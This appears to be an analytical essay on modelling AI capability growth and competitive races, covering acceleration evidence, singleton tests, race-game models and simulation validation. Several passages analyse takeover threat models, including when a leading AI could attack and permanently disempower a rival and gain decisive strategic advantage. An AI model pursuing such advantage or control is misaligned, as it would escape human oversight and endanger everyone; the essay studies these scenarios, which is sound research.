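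Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* favours an explanation of the second kind. It dates the acceleration to about when companies began using much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and letting models reason at length before answering. An index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark showed no acceleration. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training had not focused on.

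*nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks the trend down by company. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company's line is nearly straight before and after the change. If feedback from AI to research were compounding, each line should keep getting steeper, but each steepens only once. nostalgebraist suspects the cause is the same change in training methods, adopted at different times.

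This matters for simulated races as well as for q. OpenAI overtook its rivals after its step, and Anthropic caught up after its own. In Langley's noiseless trials, every agent has the same growth law, so such overtaking cannot happen.

Ge and colleagues' forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, so the second half of 2026 is the first good chance to see which is more accurate. No plateau has appeared. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. The S-curve model is still consistent with this if there has been another breakthrough, but a model that can add a new S-curve whenever growth continues is very hard to refute.

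### What a faster fall in loss says about q

The sharpest acceleration is in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

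Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, so this is good evidence that pretraining had not run out of improvements, but much weaker evidence about q.

The factor of seven depends partly on a long stall. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, released about a year later. The loss then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The rate of 0.022 is an average over the one fast year and the flat years that followed. The 2026 rate is only about twice as fast as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was about 0.08 in a year, though a single step is thin evidence too.

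In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that the jump is mostly OpenAI catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems and applied the accumulated ideas using computing power that was already available. The rate would then fall back once the backlog was gone. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

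The shape of the curve could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Ord is concerned about this and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, but doubts that it explains the acceleration. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the published figures if they don't correct for it.

Loss is also bounded. Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, and nobody knows how far above. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the measure's problems. A modeller could remove the bound by defining S as 1 divided by the distance to the floor, but the result depends on where the floor is. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results at a loss of about 0.76, and the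 company expects further transformative abilities at about 0.69.

| Assumed floor | S multiplies by, from 0.91 to 0.76 | S multiplies by, from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| 0.65 | 2.36 | 2.75 |

The second step is larger than the first with a floor of 0.65 and smaller with the lower floors. The choice of floor therefore affects the fit much as the 5% of flawed questions do, except that a floor set too high makes growth look faster.

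Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov (2026) estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that openly released reasoning models with the same loss still gain capability 52% as fast as the best open models do. Larsen and colleagues give the more extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

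In 2026, loss broke its trend, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesised in December that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Until the gap is explained, whether a modeller finds an acceleration can depend on which measure they choose.

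Even a perfect conversion from loss to capability would not show what caused growth to speed up. If S rose tenfold while its growth rate rose by a factor of 7.1, the formula gives a q of 1.85. If S rose a thousandfold, it gives 1.28. Both values assume that only S changed the pace, which gw's account contradicts. The gains may also come from sources that AI researchers affect unequally. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports small-scale experiments covering 2019 to 2025, in which better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

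Estimating q properly would require measuring how much research speeds up when the AI systems doing it improve, controlling for computing power and staff. METR had unusual access to such evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, and even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

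## When a simulated lead counts as lasting control

A modeller who knew the exact growth exponent would still have to decide when the leader of a simulated race has gained lasting control. Modellers use four tests for this, and each assumes something different about how capability turns into power.

| The leader is a singleton if | Assumption about power |
|---|---|
| the ratio of capabilities goes to infinity | Some ratio is enough for control, and the growth law holds until the leader reaches it |
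| the ratio passes a set number | Power depends on relative capability, and the modeller knows how large a ratio is enough |
| it passes a threshold first | Power depends on the leader's own level and takes effect at once |
| the gap no longer closes | A rival that is falling behind now will not recover later |

The tests can give different results for the same race. Suppose two economies start at the same size and grow at continuous rates of 5.1% and 5.0% a year. The gap never closes, and the ratio eventually passes every finite number, so the faster economy counts as a singleton under both the first and last tests. But it is only 2% ahead after 20 years, and it needs about 2,300 years to become ten times as large as the other. Langley's theorem avoids this problem by requiring the ratio to become infinite before a fixed date. The result of a test that uses a set ratio depends on how capability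 is measured, since a tenfold lead in S is a hundredfold lead in S².

### Decisive strategic advantage and the height of the ceiling

A modeller wants to detect a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom defines this as an ability, so an agent can have it without ever using it to dominate the world. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, makes the definition more specific by requiring the agent to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make.

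Takahashi argues that a slight lead would not give an agent lasting control. To block its opponents' moves, the agent has to predict them, and for many prediction problems the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For example, if looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much computing power, a tenfold lead lets the agent look one extra move ahead, and a 217,500-fold lead about five.

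Analysts also disagree about whether any lead in AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Some fear that a superintelligence could locate an opponent's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures, and others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A model that contains only S cannot help decide between these views.

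Takahashi uses decisive strategic advantage to distinguish four possible futures. In the singleton scenario, one agent improves itself until it has the advantage. In the multipolar scenario, agents stall before that point for an outside reason, such as an international treaty. In the ecosystem scenario, they stall because machine intelligence has reached an intrinsic limit, and many interdependent agents coexist. In the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to operate without human instructions. A singleton remains possible in the multipolar scenario because a treaty can break down, whereas a technical limit below the level needed for the advantage rules one out.

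The simulated outcome then depends on whether the ceiling is above or below the level at which a lead becomes decisive, even if the modeller chose the ceiling for convenience. For example, if a tenfold lead is decisive in the two-agent race with q = 1.5, a ceiling of 2,000 produces Takahashi's ecosystem and a ceiling of 2,500 produces a singleton.

Even a ceiling above the decisive level may not be enough for lasting control. If one time unit is ten months, a hard ceiling of 2,500 keeps the lead above tenfold for only about three days, and a ceiling of 100 million does so for about six weeks. Takahashi assumes that temporary imbalances between agents normally fade, but adds that an agent with a lucky lead might make it decisive before the others catch up. Whether it can do so depends on how fast it can act, which can't be inferred from the height of the ceiling.

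### Races with a finish line

The question of when a lead counts as lasting control doesn't arise in many models of AI competition, because their rules guarantee a winner in every run. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* traces these models back to economists' models of patent races. The law ensures that a patent race has one winner, but nothing comparable does so for AI.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams.

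Some team wins every race, however small its margin, so the model provides no evidence about how likely a single winner is. It can still show how teams would behave if they believed that only the first AI would count. The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster for µ = 2, which makes the range of capabilities twice as large as the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions:

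| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in these cases, as one would expect. More information raises it too, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When teams know everyone's capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The size of the lead therefore affects how safe the winner is, but not which team wins.

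Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use a race of W steps. A safe developer completes one step per round. An unsafe one moves s times as fast, but has a probability p of losing everything. The first to finish gets a prize, which developers share if they tie, and successful strategies spread by imitation. When the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way, the outcome depends on p:

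- Above 1 − 1/(3s), safe development is better for the group, and it spreads.
- Between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), safe development is better for the group, but unsafe development spreads.
- Below 1 − 1/s, unsafe development is better for the group, and it spreads.

For s = 1.5 the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78, so competition harms the developers over a wide range of risks. Much of that range comes from the rule that the winner takes everything. Before allowing for speed and risk, two developers who make the same choice about safety each get half the prize, while an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets all of it. If the loser instead received a quarter of the prize, the upper boundary would fall from 0.78 to 0.53 and the harmful range would shrink by more than half.

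The length of the race also matters. At p = 0.6, unsafe development takes over in a short race, but safe strategies take over in a very long one, where income earned along the way outweighs the prize. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know how far away the finish is, because a rule that helps in one case can do harm in another.

Newer experiments still use a single prize. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the company with the most progress after a hidden number of rounds receives 100 points, with ties split. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which uses a similar rule, attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, rather than to players' attitudes to risk alone. That finding requires only that players want the prize, so it can hold even if the winner of a real race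 would not gain supremacy.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the winner's advantage as an adjustable number, W. With a lead of Δ and uncertainty σ, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), so a lead equal to σ gives it a 73% chance. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the winner takes everything when W is 1 and the order of arrival doesn't matter when W is 0. The advantage is still an input, but a modeller can vary it to find how large it must be to produce a given result.

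### RAND's model of a lead that sustains itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses the model to determine whether a lead lasts. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which feedback within the economy keeps widening the leader's lead, so that the follower's policies cannot restore the balance in time. The definition does not include the power to coerce, and Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would become political or military dominance.

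The model follows a leading and a following bloc of countries through the gaps between them in technology (x), in how widely they use AI (z), in hardware (h) and, in some versions, in capital. The gaps are differences between logarithms, so a gap of 2.3 is a tenfold ratio. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps follow

dx/dt = λx · x + β · z

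dz/dt = ρ · x + λz · z

A negative λ closes a gap, for instance because the follower copies the leader. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ how much better technology increases use. Three loops can make the gaps widen:

- Better AI speeds up AI research, so that λx is above zero.
- Wider use improves the technology, which leads to still wider use. Even if both λs are negative, this loop wins when β · ρ is larger than λx · λz.
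- Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use, more learning and still higher income. This loop operates when hardware is scarce.

In Sytsma's example of the second loop, both λs are −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. If hardware stays plentiful, the gaps double about once a year. The gaps are logarithms, so each doubling squares the ratio, from 10 to 100 and then to 10,000. But the ratio is finite at every date, so it never passes Langley's test. With only the λx term, the technology gap widens as it would between two agents that grow at λx · S · ln S. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

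Sytsma runs the model with plentiful or scarce hardware and with fast or slow investment. Slow investment delays the widening of the gap but does not prevent it. Scarce hardware holds the leader back at first but can later protect its lead, because the richer bloc can build more hardware.

The Monte Carlo analysis consists of 4,000 runs of 20 years each, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. Its second test is whether the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's. At that ratio, a leader that spends 10% of its income on hardware spends ten times the follower's entire income.

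| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, ratio below 100 | Ratio reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gap keeps widening in about 79% of all runs and reaches a hundredfold in about 51%. The runs where it keeps widening but does not reach a hundredfold end with an average income ratio of only 1.3, so the leader is on average just 30% richer after 20 years. A modeller who treats any gap that no longer closes as a singleton would count all of these runs.

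The 79% also depends heavily on the range for λx, which the simulation draws evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Any positive value makes the gap widen whatever the other parameters are, so about 62.5% of runs diverge by construction. With a range from −0.50 to 0.30, that share would be 37.5%. Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold ratio, 1,942 have a positive λx. Roughly 78% of runs with a positive λx reach that ratio, compared with about 5% of the others. The model supports Sytsma's conclusion that economic dominance does not require an intelligence explosion, but such dominance is rare without one in these simulations.

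The upper limit of 0.50 for λx comes from estimates that automated research could make software progress about four times as fast. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for overall technology and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a gap between the blocs, which gives 0.53 per year. That figure is the speed at which the gap would widen, but the model multiplies λx by the gap itself, so the leader's speed advantage grows with its lead.

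Sytsma also tests what the follower can do once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest set of policies, which restricts the leader's chips, learning and reinvestment, prevents a hundredfold ratio in 93% of runs without a positive λx but in only 12% of runs with one. This contrast may partly reflect the size of the policies, since the strongest set lowers λx by 0.06, enough to bring it to zero in 12% of draws between 0 and 0.50.

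### Whether a short lead is enough

The runs with a positive λx take about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold ratio. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a much shorter lead could be decisive, even in a soft takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If the required lead shrinks in proportion to the speedup, 0.3 to 3 years would be enough.

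Leads of that length are common in technology today. Kokotajlo also expected secrets to leak only slightly faster than they do now, because people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

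Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step because he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project is 100 ideas ahead in a field that advances by 100 ideas a year, so its lead is one year. Progress then becomes ten times as fast, but the project makes and keeps secret only 10% of the new discoveries it uses, and everyone shares the rest. A year later it is 200 ideas ahead, but rivals can now close that gap in about ten weeks. The lead in time would stay constant, as it does between agents that do not interact, only if every project kept all its discoveries secret.

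Counting in ideas also shows that faster progress alone does not make a lead decisive. Thirty years at 100 ideas a year produces 3,000 ideas, as does three years at 1,000 a year, but the project in the example has 200. Kokotajlo still thought that a short lead could be decisive, but now saw a strong force working against it when many projects contribute to progress. A single company that did 30% of the important research could probably still gain the advantage.

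Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, measure everything in time. In their simplest model, the first AI to complete its takeoff attacks its rival as soon as it can, and the rival prepares a defence as soon as it can. Let A be the time needed to plan and carry out the attack, D the time needed for the defence, and L the rival's lag. The leader wins if

A < L + D

The length of the takeoff doesn't affect who wins, because it is the same for both AIs. If the lag averages 60 time units, the attack 6 and the defence 3, the leader is almost certain to win. If the lag averages 15 and the attack 30, with the defence still averaging 3, the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%.

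This result contradicts Bostrom's argument that the shape of the takeoff matters. Bostrom imagined an AI that takes nine months to get from human level to a "crossover point" and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then have strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover, which Bostrom considered decisive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that the shape of the curve does not change A, D or L. They accept that the shape could matter if the chance of a successful attack depended on the two sides' relative capability.

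Both positions can be right, depending on the capability levels that attack and defence require. If both require the same level, L is the lag. If they require different levels, L has to be the time from when the leader can begin an attack to when the rival can begin a defence. In Bostrom's example, if attack requires strong superintelligence and defence requires only the crossover level, L is three months instead of six. If the stage from crossover to strong superintelligence took eight months instead of three, L would be minus two months, because the rival could begin its defence before the leader could begin its attack.

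### Applying the test to a simulation

A modeller can read L from any run that continues after the leader's arrival. In the two-agent race with q = 1.5, suppose an agent needs a capability of 10,000 to attack, and one time unit is again ten months:

| Capability needed for defence | L |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 days |
| 1,000 | 15 days |
| 100 | −26 days |

With a lag L of 28 days, a leader that can attack within three weeks wins however quickly the rival could have defended itself. A leader that needs ten weeks wins only if the defence takes more than six weeks. Raising the ceiling above 10,000 increases the peak ratio but doesn't change who wins. The rule for sharing resources can change the outcome completely. The lag would be more than 900 years on this scale in the earlier example, where the leader kept its share of the pool after reaching a ceiling of 10,000.

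A and D have to come from outside the capability model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. Large investments may favour the defender, who can then find and repair most weaknesses. More rivals also make a singleton less likely, because the leader has to satisfy the inequality against each of them while dividing its effort. An AI that is unsure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack.

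Some defences exist before the race begins. A country with nuclear submarines already has a defence against many kinds of attack, so a short A gives the leader no advantage unless its AI finds a way around the submarines. If it does, D is the time the country needs to develop a countermeasure. The country might also act before the leader is ready. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

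The inequality covers a single attack, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as something that permanently disempowers an undefended rival. To claim lasting control, a modeller therefore also has to explain why the defeated rival could not rebuild and why no later entrant could take its place.

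## How modellers test whether a result is an artefact

A modeller can test whether a simulated singleton is an artefact by changing an assumption that should not matter and rerunning the model. If the singleton disappears, that assumption helped produce it. Numerical tests come first, because a comparison between two versions of a model is unreliable if the program solves either one inaccurately.

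| Change | Record | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply or divide the maximum by 100 | Winner, ratio, lag | The verdict moves with the maximum |
| Replace S with a variable that stays finite | Each agent's blow-up time | The original program gives different times, or none |
| Halve the time step, several times | The same results at the same dates | They don't settle |
| Switch off one mechanism | Ratio, lag | The result survives without its supposed cause |
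| Start the agents equal | How often each wins | One of them keeps winning |
| Swap the agents' labels | Winner | The win stays with the label |
| Use another growth law that matches at the start | The lead at the same capability | The singleton disappears |
| Vary parameters together | Outcome for every combination | A combination reverses the result |
| Set inputs to extreme values | Behaviour of the whole model | It does something absurd |

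### Moving the maximum

In the race between two independent agents with q = 1.5, which start at 1.1 and 1.0, raising the stopping cap from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the ratio between them by 15. Raising the cap another hundredfold multiplies the ratio by 71, and a further hundredfold increase multiplies it by 96. The lag between the agents stays the same throughout, so the ratio is an artefact of the cap but the lag is not.

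Modellers have to change an assumption by a large amount to test whether a result depends on it. Raising the cap from 10,000 to 11,000 increases the ratio by only 8%, so a modeller who tried nothing else might call the result robust.

Modellers should record a run that ends at a cap as unfinished. Medical researchers do something similar when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They record that a patient survived at least five years, rather than that the patient died at five years. For a capped run, the modeller would record that the leader reached 10,000 at t = 1.887 with the follower at 313. Langley's noise trials, scored this way, would have produced 300 unfinished runs at each noise level instead of 300 singletons. The modeller could then continue those runs under a stated rule for what the leader does at the cap.

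### A variable that reaches zero

Blow-up causes trouble only because S becomes infinite. With q = 1.5, the program can track u = S^(−1/2) instead, which falls in a straight line and reaches 0 at the blow-up. Even a crude program computes a straight line exactly, and it can interpolate between two steps to find when u reaches 0. This gives both blow-up times correctly, 1.907 and 2.000, without a cap.

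The same variable also explains why the cap affects the ratio so much. A cap of 10,000 corresponds to u = 0.01 and a cap of 100 million to u = 0.0001. The ratio rises nearly 7,000-fold between these two points, which are about 1% of the leader's path apart.

The program must stop an agent when its u reaches 0. If it continues, u becomes negative, and squaring removes the minus sign when the program converts back with S = 1/u². At t = 2.0 the leader's u would be −0.0465, and the program would report a capability of 462 for an agent whose capability had already become infinite. The follower, whose u would just be reaching 0, would appear to be infinitely far ahead.

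For other growth laws, the modeller can use the time left before an agent's capability blows up, which is the integral of dS/f(S) from its present capability to infinity. The time left falls by exactly 1 per time unit. If the integral is infinite, there is no blow-up, and any infinity in the output comes from the program.

### Halving the time step

A fixed-step program can't reach infinity, so it keeps running past the blow-up date. In the runs below, the program computes each step's growth from the value at the start of that step. It stops at the first step that takes the leader above 10,000, then sets the leader's value to 10,000 before computing the ratio.

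| Time step | Leader at t = 1.5 | Leader at t = 2.0 | Leader reaches 10,000 | Ratio scored there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.0 | 92 | 2.500 | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 15.8 | 349 | 2.200 | 6.0 |
| 0.025 | 19.0 | 2,400 | 2.050 | 12 |
| 0.0125 | 21.2 | 151,000 | 1.975 | 17 |
| Exact solution | 24.2 | no finite value | 1.887 | 32 |

At t = 1.5, before either agent blows up, repeatedly halving the time step brings the simulated value closer to the exact one. At t = 2.0, after the leader's blow-up, successive halvings multiply the value by about 4, 7 and 63. This accelerating growth is a sign that the exact solution ended before t = 2.0.

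If a tenfold lead counts as a singleton, one emerges in the two programs with finer steps but not in the two with coarser steps. Even the finest step gives only about half the correct ratio.

*Validation*, an online summary of tests from John Sterman's textbook on system dynamics, includes an integration error test, in which the modeller shortens the time step. If the behaviour changes, the original step was too coarse. The same problem arises in epidemic models. *Modeling the spread of rabies in one dimension*, a guide to simulating an epidemic wave, explains that infection on a grid can't travel more than one cell per time step, so the program imposes a maximum speed that isn't in the equations.

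### Removing one mechanism at a time

In a tutorial on validating simulations, Sargent describes degeneracy tests, in which the modeller removes parts of a model or chooses inputs that disable them. For a takeoff model, the obvious parts to remove are self-improvement and competition for resources.

Suppose the two agents now share a pool with α = 1. The modeller can switch off self-improvement by making an agent's speed depend on its share of the pool but not on its own capability, and can switch off competition by giving each agent its own supply. In the last column, agents that reach a ceiling of 10,000 stay there and keep their claim on the pool.

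| Mechanisms switched on | Ratio when the leader reaches 10,000 | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,600 | 890 |
| Self-improvement only | 32 | 0.093 |
| Competition only | 1.1 | 1,860 |
| Neither | 1.00001 | 0.1 |

Without self-improvement, the ratio never rises above its starting value of 1.1. Competition makes the ratio about 80 times larger but isn't needed for a tenfold lead. Competition is, however, responsible for the long lag. With both mechanisms, the leader arrives after 2.9 time units and the follower needs another 890, while without competition the follower arrives almost immediately after the leader. "Self-improvement causes the singleton" is therefore a fair summary only if the modeller measures the ratio rather than how long the lead lasts.

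Such comparisons work only if one thing changes between the runs. Luuk compares two digital scenarios that differ only in whether ten steps need slow outside authorisation. Adding that requirement cuts the superintelligent agent's speed advantage over the regular agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

### Equal starts and swapped labels

If two agents start equal and follow the same rules with no randomness, neither should ever get ahead. If the simulation still produces a winner, something in the code must give that agent an advantage.

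The order in which a program updates the agents can create an artefact. Suppose both agents start at 1 in the shared pool, with q = 1.5 and a step of 0.1, and the program updates them one after the other. The first agent gets half the pool and grows to 1.05. The program then recalculates the shares and gives the second agent 48.8%, so the second agent grows to only 1.0488. From then on, the first agent stays ahead and gets the larger share. In Langley's standard race, a 10% head start would hide a bias this small.

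When noise makes the winner uncertain, two identical agents should each win about half the trials. In 300 trials, a win share outside roughly 44% to 56% would be suspicious. For unequal agents, modellers can swap the labels and check that the win moves with the higher starting value. If whichever agent is first in the list still wins, the result comes from the code rather than the starting values.

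### Changing the growth law

A power law is one of many curves a modeller could choose, so it helps to try a substitute that is nearly the same where the race begins. With q = 1.5, an agent's percentage growth rate is √S. The rate 1 + ½ ln S has the same value and slope at S = 1, and differs from √S by about a tenth of a percent at the leader's starting value of 1.1. Under the substitute, growth is still faster than exponential, but capability never becomes infinite.

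| Leader's capability | Ratio, power law | Ratio, substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32 | 1.7 |
| 100 million | 217,500 | 2.5 |

Under the substitute law, the leader does not get ten times ahead until its capability passes 10^21. The two laws are indistinguishable early in the race, so if a singleton appears under only one of them, that result depends on how the curve behaves where there is no data.

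*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* is easy to test this way because it labels its assumption about the frontier as structural and has published code. Replacing the model's square law for research difficulty with a simple proportion, while keeping AGI without feedback at 24 years, would reduce the time to ASI from 96 years to 56. With a cube law, ASI would take 192 years.

### Varying parameters together

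Langley's formula for how long a leader needs to get ten times ahead came from runs that varied one parameter at a time. The formula multiplies the effect of the number of agents by the effect of the initial gap. This assumes the gap matters as much with two agents as with ten, which those runs can't test.

In the shared-pool race with q = 1.5 and α = 1, the effect of the head start depends on the number of agents. Doubling the head start from 10% to 20% shortens the time to a tenfold lead by 15% with two agents and by 21% with ten. This interaction is mild, so a formula that ignored it would still be a useful rough guide, though a poor one far from the fitted range. If the leader started ten times ahead, the time to a tenfold lead would be zero, but a power law in which each doubling of the gap saves a tenth of the time would still predict about half the time of the standard race.

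The coupling exponent α and Langley's β interact much more strongly, since below the threshold the lead widens only when α exceeds β. Suppose a modeller starts at α = 1 and β = 0.2, varies α from 0.3 to 1.5 with β fixed, and then varies β from 0.1 to 0.9 with α fixed. The lead widens in every run because none of the runs has α below β. But α is below β in 19% of the rectangle covered by the two ranges, and there the lead shrinks.

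*Session 11*, a course page on building formal models, recommends running every combination of the relevant inputs. With five parameters at three values each, this takes 243 runs, compared with 11 when varying one parameter at a time. The page suggests starting with the tuning parameters fixed at sensible values. That is reasonable when checking whether a model behaves as intended, but a modeller testing for artefacts should vary the cap and the time step along with the other inputs from the start, since those assumptions may be producing the result.

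### Cooperation that depended on a shared clock

The best-known case of an accessory assumption changing a simulation's result comes from the study of cooperation. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a square grid, each playing the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. Whatever the other player does in this game, defecting scores at least as well as cooperating, but two cooperators score better than two defectors. After each round, every player copied the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. The players had no memory, and the rules involved no chance.

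Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in elaborate, shifting patterns. For some payoffs, the proportion of cooperators always settled at the same value whatever the starting arrangement, which raised the possibility that this value was a universal constant. The mathematician Karl Sigmund took the results as evidence that territoriality favours cooperation among living things.

In 1993, Huberman and Glance reran Nowak and May's model in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* and questioned its assumption that all players update at the same instant. Few natural populations are synchronised in this way. Animals and people act at different times, and each acts in circumstances that others have just changed.

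Huberman and Glance started with a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. When all players updated simultaneously, they reproduced Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern at generation 217. They then made the time between updates so short that at most one player changed at a time, keeping the average update rate the same. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting. In their asynchronous runs, this happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

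Huberman and Glance tested whether simultaneous updating can stand in for slow information. It might, because real players often react to what their neighbours did some time ago. They let players update one at a time, but using old scores. Longer delays led to more cooperation, but the amount depended strongly on the length of the delay, and the dynamics did not in general reduce to those of simultaneous updating.

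Their result does not hold for every payoff either. In Nowak and May's game, each player meets its eight neighbours and itself. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b from a cooperator, and every other payoff is zero. A lone defector among cooperators therefore scores 8b. Each cooperator next to it scores 8 but also has a cooperating neighbour that scores 9. If b is 1.9, the defector scores 15.2 and its neighbours copy it. If b is below 9/8, they copy the cooperator with 9 points instead, and the defector never spreads, whatever the order of updating. In 1994, Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied along these lines that cooperation can survive over part of the range of payoffs even when players do not all update at once.

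Later work made the order of updating an explicit part of the model. In *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, simultaneous updating represents populations with non-overlapping generations, and random one-at-a-time updating represents those with overlapping generations. For insects that all breed once and die, simultaneous updating is a claim about biology and therefore a core assumption. The effect can also be reversed. In *Cooperation in structured populations*, Hauert (2004) found that in the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, living on a grid promotes cooperation when players update one at a time and inhibits it when they update together.

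Huberman and Glance showed that Nowak and May's evidence that territoriality affects cooperation depended, at the payoffs in question, on updating all players at once. Nobody had defended that assumption. Territoriality may still matter to cooperation, since Huberman and Glance did not show that it is irrelevant. A takeoff program that updates every laboratory at once makes the same assumption, and a modeller can test it just as easily.

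### Building the model a second time

An independent reimplementation can expose assumptions that the original modeller didn't notice making. In *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues tried to reproduce one model's results in another, a process they called docking.

The target was Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Each site on a grid has several cultural features, each with one of several possible values. The model picks a site at random and compares one of its features with a neighbour's. If they match, the site takes on the neighbour's value for a feature on which the two differ. The run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or different in every feature, and the result is the number of distinct regions left. Axtell and Joshua Epstein rebuilt this rule inside Sugarscape, a much larger model in which agents also move, eat and trade.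 They worked from Axelrod's draft and chose not to use his code.

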